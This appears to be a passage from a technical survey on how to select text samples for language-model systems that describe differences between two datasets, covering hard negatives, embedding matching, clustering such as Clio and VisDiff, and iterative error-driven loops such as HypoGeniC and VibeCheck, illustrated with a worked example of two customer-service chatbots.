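Suppose replies of up to 120 words come from A and longer ones come from B. With labels alone, the learner has to keep halving the range in which the cutoff could lie. With contrasts, it can ask about a 10-word reply and receive one of 121 words. Because it knows this is the shortest reply with the opposite label, it has found the cutoff with one question.

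The table gives the number of questions for several kinds of rule, where ε is the error that the learner may still make and m is the number of yes-or-no properties:

| Kind of rule | Labels only | With the closest opposite example |
|---|---|---|
| A cutoff on one scale | Grows with log(1/ε) | 1 |
| A range on each of k scales | Grows with k log(1/ε) | 2 |
| All of certain properties must be present | m | 1 |
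| The same, but an extra marker reverses the label | m | m |
| An odd number of certain properties must be present | m | m − 1 or m |

In the third row, suppose the label is positive if a reply contains both a list and an apology. The learner asks about a reply with none of the m properties, and the closest positive reply has exactly those two properties. In the fourth row, changing the marker always reverses the label, so every contrast can be the same text with a different marker, and the learner may learn nothing about the other properties.

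Some rules can also remain very hard to learn even with contrasts. Mansouri and colleagues prove that, when distance is the number of properties that differ, learning chains of "if this, then that" conditions over m properties takes at least 2^(m−2) − 1 questions in the worst case, or 255 for ten properties.

The benefit depends heavily on how close the contrasting text is to the original. If all texts count as equally distant, the contrast can be any text with the opposite label. Seeing it then saves at most two questions compared with a learner that gets labels and can also request an example of each kind.

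These numbers don't apply to a language model. The learner in the theory is given the exact method for choosing contrasts and uses it to reject every rule that would have produced a different contrast. Without that information, a learner could conclude from the 10-word and 121-word replies only that the cutoff lies between them. A system could tell the proposer that each text from B is the closest available match, but a language model may not use this information consistently.

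In the theory, the labels are also always correct for the rule, but A and B overlap, so even a perfect hypothesis about lists fails on 40% of A's replies. The theory allows any combination of properties to occur, while the closest reply in a real collection may differ in dozens of ways.

Here too, a contrast helps when the distance measure suits the difference the user is looking for. If the nearest text nearly always differs in the same unimportant way, more pairs add little.

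### Hard and random negatives

The most direct evidence would come from giving a proposer the same texts from A twice, once with similar texts from B and once with random ones. Researchers who use language models to describe features inside other models face a similar choice. They show a model texts on which a feature is active and ask what the texts have in common. For negatives, they use texts on which the feature is inactive, either random ones or hard negatives that resemble the active texts.

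In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) give the explaining model 40 active excerpts and no inactive ones. They introduce inactive excerpts only afterwards, when another model uses the explanation to tell active excerpts from inactive ones. Without inactive excerpts, nothing in the explaining model's prompt rules out a description that is too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* reports that explanations tend to be too broad, and uses similar inactive sentences to expose such errors.

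Other work also uses hard negatives to check descriptions. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) finds them by joining all the active examples into one text and comparing its embedding with those of inactive examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores descriptions separately on random inactive excerpts and on excerpts where a related feature is active.

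Using closely matched texts as negatives makes the check much stricter. Suppose a feature is active on complaints about double charges, but its description is "is about billing". Tested on 50 such complaints and 50 random replies from chatbot B, the description would be true of all the complaints and about 15 of the replies, a precision of 77%. If the 50 replies were instead about other billing issues, the description would be true of all 100 texts, and its precision would fall to 50%.

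Using hard negatives to write descriptions is less common. The Delphi software library, described in *Automated Interpretability*, offers a "contrastive explainer" that puts active and inactive examples in one prompt, and it can also find hard negatives by embedding search. These features could be combined to test directly how the choice of negatives affects descriptions, but apparently nobody has published an experiment that keeps the active texts fixed and changes only the negatives.

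The closest evidence on using hard negatives in a proposer's prompt is the prompt comparison by Movva and colleagues, but it changed the active texts and the negatives together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hard negatives. For now, the main support for using them is reasoning and their success at exposing vague descriptions.

Hard negatives also have to go through the same preparation as the other texts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines a test in which a model sees excerpts with certain words marked and judges whether the marks fit the explanation. In one test dataset, the wrongly marked excerpts averaged 3.6 marks and the correctly marked ones 1.9, and the wrong marks were always in the same positions. A model could therefore score well from the marks alone. A proposer could likewise rely on a difference in preparation if, for example, the company had shortened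 the replies from B but not those from A.

### Where close pairs mislead

The most serious risk is that matching can remove the difference the user wants to find. An embedding of a whole reply may reflect its format and tone as well as its topic. If the company matched its replies exactly on lists, apologies and billing, it could still form 540 pairs, but the two replies in a pair would never differ in any of the three. The proposer would find nothing, although lists alone have a validity of 0.40. Embedding the customer's question instead avoids much of this problem because the chatbot didn't write the question. For reviews or speeches, which have no separate question, a topic label is usually safer than an embedding of the full text.

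Very close pairs can also lead to trivial answers. If two replies are identical except that one contains "sorry" and the other "apologies", the proposer can only report that choice of words. Mansouri and colleagues' example with the extra marker is an extreme case. A minimum distance between the texts would exclude near-copies. Showing many pairs and asking for a difference that recurs also helps, because accidental choices of wording should go in both directions about equally often. In 20 pairs matched on billing, by contrast, about ten have a list only in A's reply and one or two only in B's.

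Mislabelled texts are particularly harmful because nearest-neighbour matching tends to pick them. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 replies filed under chatbot B actually came from chatbot A, so a random reply from B's file has a 2% chance of being mislabelled. A reply from A that is about billing, contains a list and includes an apology is then matched to a reply in B's file with the same three properties. On average, 2.5 of the 20 mislabelled replies (12.6%) and 5.9 of the 980 correctly labelled ones (0.6%) have all three. About 30% of the possible matches are therefore mislabelled, and using one of them would mean comparing chatbot A with itself.

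Matching each text to several neighbours reduces the harm from a single bad match. *CausalCite* (2023), which matches research papers to study citations, describes one-to-one text matching as unstable and replaces the single match with a weighted average of several close ones. Since a proposer can't use an average of embeddings, the prompt can instead show three neighbours from B next to each text from A. This requires a longer prompt or fewer texts from A.

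Finally, the distance limit excludes texts that have no counterpart in the other set. If only chatbot A answers questions about a new loyalty scheme, those replies are too far from anything in B to be matched, so the pairs leave out the whole subject. The company should therefore run the proposer separately on the unmatched texts.

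## Drawing samples from clusters and subgroups

Matching leaves out any subject that only one set covers. A looser way to compare similar texts is to sort all the texts into groups and choose examples group by group. Clustering algorithms group texts with similar embeddings. The most common one, k-means, places k points in the embedding space, assigns each text to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. If the texts already have labels, such as a product or a topic, the user can use those to define subgroups, as in matching on a known variable.

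A system can fill one prompt with texts from every cluster, run the proposer separately on each cluster, or describe a cluster by contrasting it with its neighbours. These methods produce different hypotheses.

### One prompt with texts from every cluster

Here the aim is coverage, so that no large subject is missing from the prompt:

1. Pool the texts of A and B and cluster them.
2. Decide how many places in the prompt each cluster gets.
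3. Fill those places with random texts from the cluster, some from A and some from B.

In the example of the two chatbots, 10% of A's replies are about refunds, but about 12% of random samples of 20 replies contain none of them. A subject that makes up 2% of the replies is missing from two thirds of such samples. Reserving places in the sample for every cluster prevents these omissions. It also limits repetition, because 60 copies of one stock apology would fall into the same cluster and could fill only the few places reserved for it.

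If the company fills each set's places in proportion to that set's replies in each cluster, the prompt has 14 billing replies from A and 6 from B, as an average random sample does. If it instead takes equal numbers from both sets in every cluster, the two samples no longer differ in their share of billing replies, and the proposer is more likely to list differences that hold across many subjects, such as the bulleted lists.

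Sampling from every cluster barely raises the chance that the model sees one of the invented refund rules. If refunds are one of ten clusters and each cluster supplies two replies per set, the two refund replies from A include an invented rule 36% of the time, compared with 33% for a random sample of 20 replies from A.

Clustering doesn't guarantee a varied sample. *Ordered Semantically Diverse Sampling for Textual Data* (2025) compares ways of choosing 18 varied texts. One method takes three texts from each of six k-means clusters: the closest to the centre, the farthest from it and a random one. Some of the simple methods did worse than random draws. Clustering did better than random draws when the embeddings were first compressed into fewer numbers.

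### One run of the proposer per cluster

To find differences within a subject, the system can treat each cluster as a small comparison of its own:

1. Cluster the pooled texts without using the labels A and B.
2. In each cluster, draw about 20 texts from A and 20 from B.
3. Run the proposer on these texts alone.
4. Check its hypotheses on the other texts in the same cluster.

The invented rules occur in 2% of all A's replies but in 20% of its 100 refund replies. The table gives the chances for a draw of 20 replies from A:

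| Replies that the company draws from | Average number of invented rules | At least one | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.4 | 33% | 6% |
| The 700 about billing | 0.6 | 44% | 11% |
| 200, half of them about refunds | 2 | 89% | 62% |
| The 100 about refunds | 4 | 99% | 95% |

Part of this gain comes from using more prompts. Ten clusters need ten prompts, and ten random samples of 20 would also include at least one invented rule 98% of the time. But there is only a 46% chance that at least one of those random samples would contain two or more. Sampling from the refund cluster puts about four invented rules in a single prompt, next to 20 refund replies from B that have none.

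Step 4 also matters because the hypothesis has a validity of 0.20 within the refund cluster but only 0.02 over the full sets. A verifier that scored it on all the replies would rank it near the bottom.

Running the proposer on each cluster separately helps it find differences that occur in only one subject, and differences that point in opposite directions in two subjects and so cancel out when the clusters are combined. But it also repeats differences that occur in every cluster, such as the extra lists in A's replies. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) addresses a similar problem in chatbot training data, where each prompt has a chosen reply and a rejected one. For each cluster of prompts, the method measures how strongly a feature leans towards the chosen replies, then subtracts the same measure for the rest of the data. Applied to the two chatbots, this would give lists a score of 0 in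 the refund cluster (0.40 − 0.40) and the invented rules a score of 0.20 (0.20 − 0).

### ImageNetV2 and ImageNet

Dunlap and colleagues ran VisDiff on both whole collections and their subgroups, so their study illustrates the difference. ImageNet is a collection of pictures in 1,000 labelled classes that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. In 2019, Recht and colleagues published ImageNetV2, a new set that they tried to collect in the same way. Models trained on ImageNet were 11% to 14% less accurate on ImageNetV2, for reasons that remained unclear.

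With all of ImageNetV2 as A and all of ImageNet as B, the highest-scoring description was "photos taken from Instagram". Dunlap and colleagues then ran VisDiff separately on each of the 1,000 classes. These were some of the results, reworded in places:

| Class | More often true in ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|
| Dining table | People posing for a picture |
| Horizontal bar | Men's gymnastics events |
| Hand-held computer | Social media and messaging apps |
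| Palace | Buildings in an East Asian style |
| Pier | Water after dark |

The run on all the pictures had almost no chance of finding the gymnastics difference. If every class is the same size, a random sample of 20 pictures includes one from the horizontal-bar class about 2% of the time. Even a difference that held perfectly within that class would have a validity of only 0.001 over the whole collection. The separate runs produced 1,000 lists of local differences, and someone had to compare them to find a common theme. Dunlap and colleagues think several of the class results, such as the people posing at dining tables, are examples of Instagram-style photos.

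Dunlap and colleagues checked the difference in age between the collections. According to the upload dates, 72% of ImageNetV2's pictures went online between 2012 and 2013 and 28% between 2013 and 2014. The paper dates ImageNet's pictures to before 2012 in the main text and to 2010 or earlier in the appendix, but ImageNetV2 is newer either way. Dunlap and colleagues also looked at the horizontal-bar pictures and found photographs of the men's event at the 2012 Olympics.

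Instagram's role remains a conjecture based on timing, since the site grew from 50 million users in 2012 to 300 million in 2014. The upload dates come from Flickr, another photo site, so they don't show that any picture was taken from Instagram. The claim that photos with the Instagram look caused the drop in accuracy is also a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by comparing the models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 pictures with and without that look.

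The class results also call for caution. Dunlap and colleagues selected notable results from 1,000 classes. The standard version of ImageNetV2 has only ten photographs per class, so a few photographs of one event can produce a large difference.

The same paper makes another comparison at both levels. A held the pictures that CLIP classified correctly but an older model, ResNet-50, got wrong, and B held the rest. Across the 100 classes where CLIP most outperformed ResNet-50, VisDiff's top findings were general, such as brands and product labels. Within single classes, they were more concrete. For tobacco shops, which CLIP recognised 96% of the time and the older model 50%, the finding was a sign hanging from the side of a building. Both results fit earlier evidence that CLIP responds strongly to writing in pictures.

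Later systems keep the subgroups but still choose examples at random within them. Truetsch and colleagues generally compare objects of one class at a time, such as pedestrians with pedestrians, because differences between classes are rarely informative to the user. They then draw 20 pictures per set at random, as does *RadDiff* (2026), a system for medical scans.

### Describing a cluster against its neighbours

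A system can also describe the clusters first and compare the two sets afterwards. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system of this kind that Anthropic uses to study how people use its Claude models. It works as follows:

1. A small language model summarises each conversation in a sentence or two, for example by stating what the user asked for.
2. The system embeds the summaries and clusters them with k-means.
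3. A stronger model reads 50 random summaries from one cluster, together with the 50 summaries closest to the cluster's centre that belong to other clusters.
4. The model writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, which should fit the first 50 and distinguish them from the second 50.

The contrasting summaries in step 3 are hard negatives. Without them, a model might name the refund cluster "questions about payments", which also fits complaints about double charges. Including such complaints in the prompt as texts from outside the cluster can steer the model toward "requests for refunds".

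Tamkin and colleagues checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. The titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters from ordinary conversations and 96% of those from conversations that safety tools had flagged. In the flagged group, the most common fault was a title too general about the type of harm. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. These figures support the naming step as a whole, but they don't compare it with naming clusters from only the texts inside them. An accurate title can fit the neighbouring cluster too, so accuracy doesn't measure what the contrasting texts add.

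The system then compares A with B by calculating the share of each set that falls into each cluster. Tamkin and colleagues did this for languages and found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to be about elder care. *EconEvals* (2025) does the same with notes that several language models wrote while doing economic tasks. It divides each model's count in a cluster by that model's total, which matters because in one task the wordiest model wrote 6.7 times as many paragraphs as the least wordy.

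This approach finds differences in subject. For the two chatbots it would report billing, the confounder, and miss the invented rules, because the refund cluster contains 100 replies from each. The split is exact. For cluster k, let p and q be the shares of A and B that fall into it, and let a and b be the shares of those texts for which hypothesis h is true. Then

V(h) = Σₖ ½(pₖ + qₖ)(aₖ − bₖ) + Σₖ ½(aₖ + bₖ)(pₖ − qₖ)

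The first sum measures differences within clusters, and the second measures differences in cluster size. For the invented rules, the refund cluster has p = q = 0.10, a = 0.20 and b = 0, so the first sum is 0.02 and the second is 0. For "is about billing", if the clusters follow the subject, the first sum is 0 and the second is 0.40. Separate runs per cluster can reveal only the differences in the first sum, and comparing cluster sizes only those in the second.

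A cluster always differs from its neighbours in the features the algorithm used to form it, even if the data have no natural groups. *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) describes marketing data with no real clusters. The algorithm still split the customers into groups of 144 and 7, and an ordinary test wrongly reported a significant difference between them. Comparing text sets A and B inside a cluster avoids this error if the clustering never used the labels A and B.

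### Which texts to take from a cluster

Typical members seem to work best for naming a cluster. *GLEAN* (2025), a method for discovering categories in text, compares random members with those nearest the centre and with the centres of smaller clusters inside the cluster. Both alternatives did much better than random members. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) instead prefers k-means++, which is more likely to pick texts far from those already chosen, and reports that it performed consistently.

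These results don't apply to finding differences within a cluster. The refund replies nearest the centre are the most ordinary ones, and a reply that invents a rule may be further out. Random sampling picks such replies about as often as they occur in the cluster. *Anatomy of Post-Training* labels clusters using both the 30 prompts nearest the centre and 20 random ones.

### Clusters that contain only one set

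Some clusters contain texts from A but none from B. The existence of such a cluster may be the most important difference between the two sets, but the proposer has no texts from B to compare within it. The system can instead compare the cluster's texts with A's texts in mixed clusters.

*When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of comparison in a study of retrievers, models that find documents relevant to a search query. Developers train retrievers partly on hard negatives, which here means documents that look relevant but don't answer the query. Language models can write hard negatives, but adding these generated documents to the training data often made the retriever worse.

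To find out why, Zhang and colleagues took 2,000 queries, each with one relevant document, 15 hard negatives from an existing collection and three written by a language model. They clustered the embeddings of all these texts. About 24% of the generated negatives fell into clusters that contained nothing else, while no other type of text formed such clusters. They called the generated negatives in these separate clusters "bad" and those in mixed clusters "good".

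They collected 1,965 pairs of good and bad samples and asked a language model in three rounds how the two groups differed, which produced 49 hypotheses. They then tested each hypothesis on 500 separate pairs and kept those that applied to at least 20% of samples and whose frequency differed between the two groups by at least 10 percentage points. A property equally common in both groups would show a gap that large by chance in at most about 0.2% of tests.

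The largest difference was in generic, encyclopedia-like material, which appeared in 88.8% of the bad samples and 63.8% of the good ones. Bad samples also went off topic more often, by 14 percentage points. Good samples more often got a specific fact wrong, such as a name or a date, but stayed close to the subject.

Both groups came from the same model and the same instructions, so comparing them shows what sets some of the model's texts apart. Comparing all generated documents with real ones could blur that difference. But the clusters show only that the bad samples lie apart in the embedding space, which is weaker evidence than showing that these samples cause the damage in training. The groups were also unstable. When Zhang and colleagues generated the negatives three times, 1,085 queries had a negative in a single-type cluster in at least one run, but only 281 did in all three.

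### Choosing the clusters

The refund example works because the cluster contains the refund replies and little else. With a small k, these replies would join a general billing cluster, and the chance of drawing an invented rule would fall from 99% to 44%. With a very large k, they might be split among clusters too small to compare. Usually no single k is correct. Tamkin and colleagues describe their conversations as a continuous range without clear gaps, and they adjust k to the size of the dataset, sometimes using many thousands of clusters.

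Which text the system embeds matters as much. As in matching, embedding whole replies can hide the difference in list use, and embedding only the customer's question avoids this. Clio's summaries serve a similar purpose, since summaries of the topic produce different clusters from summaries of the user's prompting style. Other methods build the user's goal into the clustering.

Drawing equally from every cluster can overrepresent small ones. If ten clusters each supply two of the 20 replies from A, a cluster with ten of A's 1,000 replies makes up 10% of the sample, ten times its real share. When each cluster gets a separate run, small clusters produce accidental differences. With five texts per set, a property that occurs in half of both sets will appear in at least three more texts from A than from the other set about 5% of the time, and any text has many such properties.

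Setting a minimum cluster size removes these clusters but may also remove rare findings. Clio drops small clusters to protect privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of those protections, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of the cutoff. If the embedding had put the 20 invented refund rules in their own cluster, that cutoff would have removed it.

Separate runs also produce more hypotheses. With VisDiff's usual settings, 1,000 classes yield up to 30,000 candidates, and about 1,500 of those would pass its significance threshold of 0.05 even if none were true, so the user has to correct for the number of tests. The amount of computation need not rise as much. Checking 30 hypotheses on all 2,000 chatbot replies takes 60,000 judgements, the same number as checking 30 hypotheses in each of ten clusters of 200. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a Clio run on 100,000 conversations would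 cost $48.81, including $45 for summarising the conversations and $3.75 for naming 1,000 clusters.

### Clusters compared with random draws

No published experiment seems to have compared giving a proposer random samples with giving it cluster-based samples while keeping the number of prompts and the verifier the same. The nearest recent comparison is by Rangreji, Zhong and Field (2026), in *The Effect of Document Selection on Query-focused Text Analysis*. They tested seven ways of choosing 1,000 documents from about 171,000, then used four methods to find topics relevant to a researcher's question. None of the seven used clusters, but several used search, which also picks out a subgroup.

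When TopicGPT, a method based on a language model, was given random medical papers about COVID-19, the topics it found had an average relevance of 0.16. When a search combining keywords and embeddings chose the papers, the average was 0.44, but the topics were less varied. HiCode, another method, which includes the question in its prompts, showed only a small gap (0.65 against 0.68).

A company that already suspects a problem with refunds could therefore search for refund replies and compare those, without clustering. If it doesn't suspect a problem, it won't know what to search for, but it can still reach the refund replies by running the proposer on every cluster.

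## Texts that earlier hypotheses leave unexplained

When a system draws a new random sample for each round, the strongest difference keeps coming back, as construction work did in the comparison of Singapore and Boston. With the two chatbots, A's 20 replies contain more bulleted lists than B's in over 99% of draws, so in almost every round lists will take places that could have gone to a weaker difference, such as apologies. The company can tell the proposer which hypotheses it already has, but the prompt will still be full of lists. A system can instead choose texts for the next round that the current hypotheses fail to explain.

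### The general loop

1. Run the proposer and the verifier on random samples, and accept the best hypotheses.
2. Fit a simple predictor, such as a logistic regression, that guesses whether a text comes from A or B from the accepted hypotheses alone.
3. Find the texts that the predictor gets wrong, or those for which no accepted hypothesis is true.
4. Draw the next sample from these texts and ask for differences that aren't on the list yet.
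5. Verify the new hypotheses, keep those that improve the predictor, and go back to step 2.
6. Stop when new hypotheses no longer improve it.

The refinement step in *Explaining Datasets in Words* follows a similar idea, but fits a new direction to find what the other hypotheses miss.

The loop resembles boosting, an older technique for combining many weak rules into an accurate classifier. *Escaping Collapse* (2025), a paper on training data for language models, briefly describes it. Each round finds a rule that beats random guessing on the weighted examples, then shifts weight towards the examples that remain difficult. If every rule beats guessing by at least β, the number of rounds needed to reduce the error to ε grows with log(1/ε)/β². Using apologies alone to classify the chatbots' replies gives the right answer 60% of the time, so β is 0.10. Using the invented refund rules gives the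 right answer 51% of the time, so β is 0.01, and a process that found only rules this weak could need 100 times as many rounds.

### How a known difference comes back reversed

Suppose the company has accepted "contains a bulleted list". The predictor then assigns replies with a list to A and all others to B, which is correct for 70% of replies. It misclassifies A's 400 replies without lists and B's 200 replies with them. If the next sample comes only from these misclassified replies, every reply from B will contain a list and none from A will. This selection creates the most visible pattern in the prompt, so the proposer will reasonably suggest that chatbot B uses lists and chatbot A doesn't. The verifier will reject this hypothesis because its validity is −0.40.

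Other ways of drawing the next sample avoid the reversal:

| Source of the next sample | A's replies with a list | B's replies with a list |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 60% | 20% |
| Misjudged replies only | 0% | 100% |
| All replies, with half the total weight on the misjudged ones | 39% | 37% |
| Only replies without a list | 0% | 0% |
| Only replies with a list | 100% | 100% |

The third row follows AdaBoost, the most common version of boosting, which sets the weights so that the latest rule does no better than guessing. Apologies are independent of lists, so in every row 30% of A's replies and 10% of B's contain an apology. The last three rows remove all or nearly all of the list difference, which makes the difference in apologies more prominent.

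The simplest choice is to compare only replies without lists. Apologies and billing replies are still as common in the prompt as in an ordinary random sample, so the proposer will probably name billing first. The company should add billing to the predictor even though it is a confounder, because it can then exclude billing replies from the next comparison. That leaves 120 replies from A and 560 from B, and apologies are the only planned difference between the two groups.

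This becomes impractical after many rounds. Ten yes-or-no hypotheses divide the replies into up to 1,024 groups, more groups than there are replies in each set. The company could then require the two samples to agree only on the two or three strongest hypotheses, or use weights as in the third row.

### How three systems choose the next texts

HypoGeniC, one of the methods in the comparison with sparse autoencoders, generates new hypotheses from examples that earlier hypotheses predicted wrongly. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, designed it to find rules that predict a label, such as which of two tweets gets more retweets. A language model writes the first hypotheses from ten labelled examples. It then goes through the training examples one at a time, predicting each example's label once with each of the highest-ranked hypotheses. If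 enough of these predictions are wrong, the example joins a pool. Once the pool holds ten examples, the model writes new hypotheses from them, and the system empties the pool and keeps the hypotheses with the highest rewards.

The reward of a hypothesis is its accuracy so far plus a bonus for having had few tests:

reward = accuracy + 0.5 × √(log t / n)

Here t is the number of training examples the system has processed and n is the number used to test this hypothesis. After 100 examples, a hypothesis that has been right on 65% of 90 tests has a reward of 0.76. One that has been right on 60% of 10 tests has a reward of 0.94, so the system tries it again sooner.

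HypoGeniC is vulnerable to the reversal. Its prompt contains the wrongly predicted examples but not the current hypotheses, so the model cannot tell from the prompt that the pattern is an artefact. The system also calculates a new hypothesis's initial accuracy on the ten examples that prompted it and the ten the system started with. If lists dominated the earlier hypotheses, "replies without lists come from A" could be right on all ten wrongly predicted examples and about three of the other ten. It would start with an accuracy of 65%, although its true accuracy is 30%, and would lose its place only after further tests.

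*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares two language models' replies to the same prompts. Each hypothesis is a scale, such as formal to friendly, and two judging models decide which reply in each pair is higher on the scale. In each round, GPT-4o reads 20 pairs, usually five at a time, and suggests scales. The system drops scales on which the judges agree too little or the compared models hardly differ. It then fits a logistic regression to predict which model wrote which reply, shows GPT-4o the pairs that the regression got wrong, and prompts it for scales that aren't in the current set.

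The reversal is weaker when the texts are paired. Suppose both chatbots answer the same questions and use lists independently of each other. In 100 pairs, only A's reply has a list in 48, only B's has one in 8, and in the other 44 both replies have a list or neither does. A predictor based on lists misjudges the 8 and, because it has to guess, about half of the 44. In a sample of 20 misjudged pairs, about five show the reversed difference and about 15 show no difference in lists. If GPT-4o still proposed the reversed difference, that hypothesis would measure the same thing as the earlier one and would not improve the regression.

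The third system works with texts that no hypothesis covers. *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023) sorts one collection into groups that fit a user's goal, such as grouping comments by the kind of mistake they criticise. A proposer reads random texts and suggests descriptions of groups until there are 30 to 50. A second model checks every description on every text. An optimisation method then picks a fixed number of descriptions so that, as far as possible, each text fits exactly one. In the next round, the proposer reads the texts that fit no description. The system runs five rounds.

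Choosing uncovered texts can't produce the reversal. If the company used this rule on its two sets, no reply in the new prompt would have any accepted property, whichever chatbot wrote it, just as when it compares only replies that lack lists. After the company has accepted lists, billing and apologies, 84 uncovered replies remain in A and 504 in B.

More recent systems give the proposer more than the errors. The prompt in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) contains misclassified examples, the classes that the classifier most often confuses, and the share of each class for which each feature is true. It also includes scores for how necessary each feature is to the classifier, with an instruction to replace the unnecessary ones. Alongside B's replies with lists, such a prompt would give the share of replies with lists in each set (60% of A and 20% of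 B), which should make the reversal easier to recognise.

*From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) applies the loop to tables of data. A language model reads the examples with the largest prediction errors and writes hypotheses about why those predictions fail. A second step turns each hypothesis into a formula that a computer can test, and the system refines the formula on the examples where it still fails. Ranking texts by error size wouldn't avoid the reversal. With lists as the only hypothesis, chatbot B's replies with lists would have the largest errors (0.75), followed by A's replies without lists (0.67).

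### What the extra rounds add

All three teams compared their full system with a version that had no later rounds. The table gives prediction accuracy for HypoGeniC, averaged over three language models, and for VibeCheck. For goal-driven clustering, it gives F1 as a percentage, averaged over the groups.

| System and task | First round only | With later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| HypoGeniC: genuine or fake hotel reviews | 62.2 | 68.0 |
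| HypoGeniC: headline with more clicks | 53.7 | 61.8 |
| HypoGeniC: tweet with more retweets | 54.9 | 61.9 |
| VibeCheck: all chats | 68.7 | 80.3 |
| VibeCheck: science, maths and coding | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| VibeCheck: writing and conversation | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| Clustering: AG News, 4 topics | 88 | 87 |
| Clustering: DBPedia, 14 topics | 60 | 71 |
| Clustering: New York Times, 9 topics | 48 | 70 |
| Clustering: New York Times, 10 locations | 77 | 76 |

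HypoGeniC's gains are less certain than they look. Most of the improvement on headlines and tweets comes from GPT-3.5, which scored 44% and 45% without updates, below the 50% expected from guessing. Zhou and colleagues note that in the version without updates, the training examples didn't always fit in GPT-3.5's short context window. The other two models, Claude 2.1 and Mixtral, gained an average of 2.3 points on headlines and 2.5 on tweets. Each test had 300 examples, so a single score has a margin of error of more than five points either way.

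The table also gives the best result across several settings, including different ways of combining hypotheses into a prediction. Zhou and colleagues separately report results with 200 training examples where each prediction uses only the most accurate hypothesis, as in the version without updates. In those results, Claude 2.1 and Mixtral scored 0.3 points lower on average over the three tasks than they did without updates. The comparison is imperfect because the scores without updates may also be the best of several settings, but it suggests that much of the gain for these models came from combining hypotheses or choosing favourable settings.

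VibeCheck has better evidence. The chats compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the test on all chats had 839 pairs, so a gain of almost 12 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two subsets had only about 300 pairs each, so the gains of three points there could be. Both versions used their ten best scales, so the later rounds must have found scales that separated the models better. But those scales hardly helped to predict which reply users preferred. Accuracy on all chats went from 60.0% to 59.3%.

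Extra rounds helped clustering most on two collections with many topics, where a first sample is more likely to miss some. They didn't help on AG News, which has only four topics. But the number of groups can't fully explain the difference, because extra rounds also didn't improve the sorting of New York Times articles into ten locations. A proposer given location as the goal may be able to suggest the right countries from only a few articles.

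None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the selection rule, because later rounds also let the proposer read more texts and suggest more hypotheses. VibeCheck's three rounds used 60 pairs, compared with 20 in one round. A fair test would compare three rounds that return to misjudged texts with three rounds of random texts, using the same verifier and the same list of known hypotheses in the prompt. Without such a test, the evidence supports running several rounds but doesn't establish that choosing misjudged texts is better than choosing texts at random.

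### Differences that count as explained

The loop can also overlook texts that the predictor classifies correctly for an unrelated reason. Suppose the company has accepted hypotheses about lists, billing and apologies, and 20 of chatbot A's billing replies contain an invented refund rule. These replies contain lists and apologies as often as A's other billing replies. The predictor correctly assigns about 14 of the 20 to A because they are about billing and contain a list or an apology. Those 14 never enter the pool of errors, although none of the accepted hypotheses mentions an invented rule. Selecting uncovered texts would miss all 20, because they are about billing and so count as covered. Running the proposer on the refund cluster avoids this problem.

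If the first difference is very strong, the loop can end before it finds any others. When Dunlap and colleagues compared picture captions by GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash, one round was enough to identify the model in 99% of test pairs. At that rate, the predictor would get about three of their 323 training pairs wrong, too few for another round. The captions may differ in other ways that interest a user, but the predictor is accurate without them. To find them, the user would have to compare pairs whose two captions score alike on the strongest scales, if any exist, or return to random samples and tell the proposer what to ignore.

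More rounds also can't help with a property that the proposer doesn't recognise. Dunlap and colleagues tested VibeCheck on answers by people and GPT-3.5 that 200 readers had already compared. It found most of the differences the readers had listed, but missed that GPT-3.5 sometimes makes up facts. They attribute this omission to a weakness of the proposer, which is itself a GPT model. A proposer would have the same difficulty with the invented refund rules if the company left its real policy out of the prompt.

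### Noise in the later rounds

As the hypotheses improve, mislabelled texts make up a growing share of the errors. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 texts in A's file really came from B. A predictor that is right about 98% of the time on correctly labelled texts misjudges about 20 of the other 980. It also assigns nearly all of the 20 mislabelled texts to B, and these count as errors because the file labels them as A's. About half of the texts from A's file in the next prompt would then be mislabelled. The problem would be smaller with the two chatbots because their replies overlap so much. A predictor that uses all three known properties is right only about 73% of the time, and about 4% of the misjudged replies in A's file would be mislabelled.

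Overlap creates a different kind of noise. Most of the 27% of replies that this predictor gets wrong are ordinary. Some of A's replies have no list and no apology, and there may be no further difference to find in them. A proposer that has to name a difference anyway will name an accident of the sample, such as "mentions a tracking number in the first sentence". *Literature Meets Data* (2024), a follow-up to HypoGeniC, warns that hypotheses from data can fit one dataset too closely, and combines them with hypotheses from published research.

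HypoGeniC generates new hypotheses less often as training goes on, because it raises the number of wrong predictions an example needs to enter the pool. This saves effort, but later prompts then contain only texts that many hypotheses misjudge, and these are the most likely to be mislabelled or odd. Late hypotheses also have few remaining examples to be tested on, so Zhou and colleagues include the first ten examples when they calculate a new hypothesis's accuracy.

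Some evidence suggests that hypotheses generated from unexplained texts don't have to be narrow. When Zhou and colleagues applied HypoGeniC's hypotheses about fake hotel reviews to reviews from other websites and more cities, accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa model's accuracy fell by 11 points. But they didn't separate early hypotheses from late ones, so the early ones may account for this.

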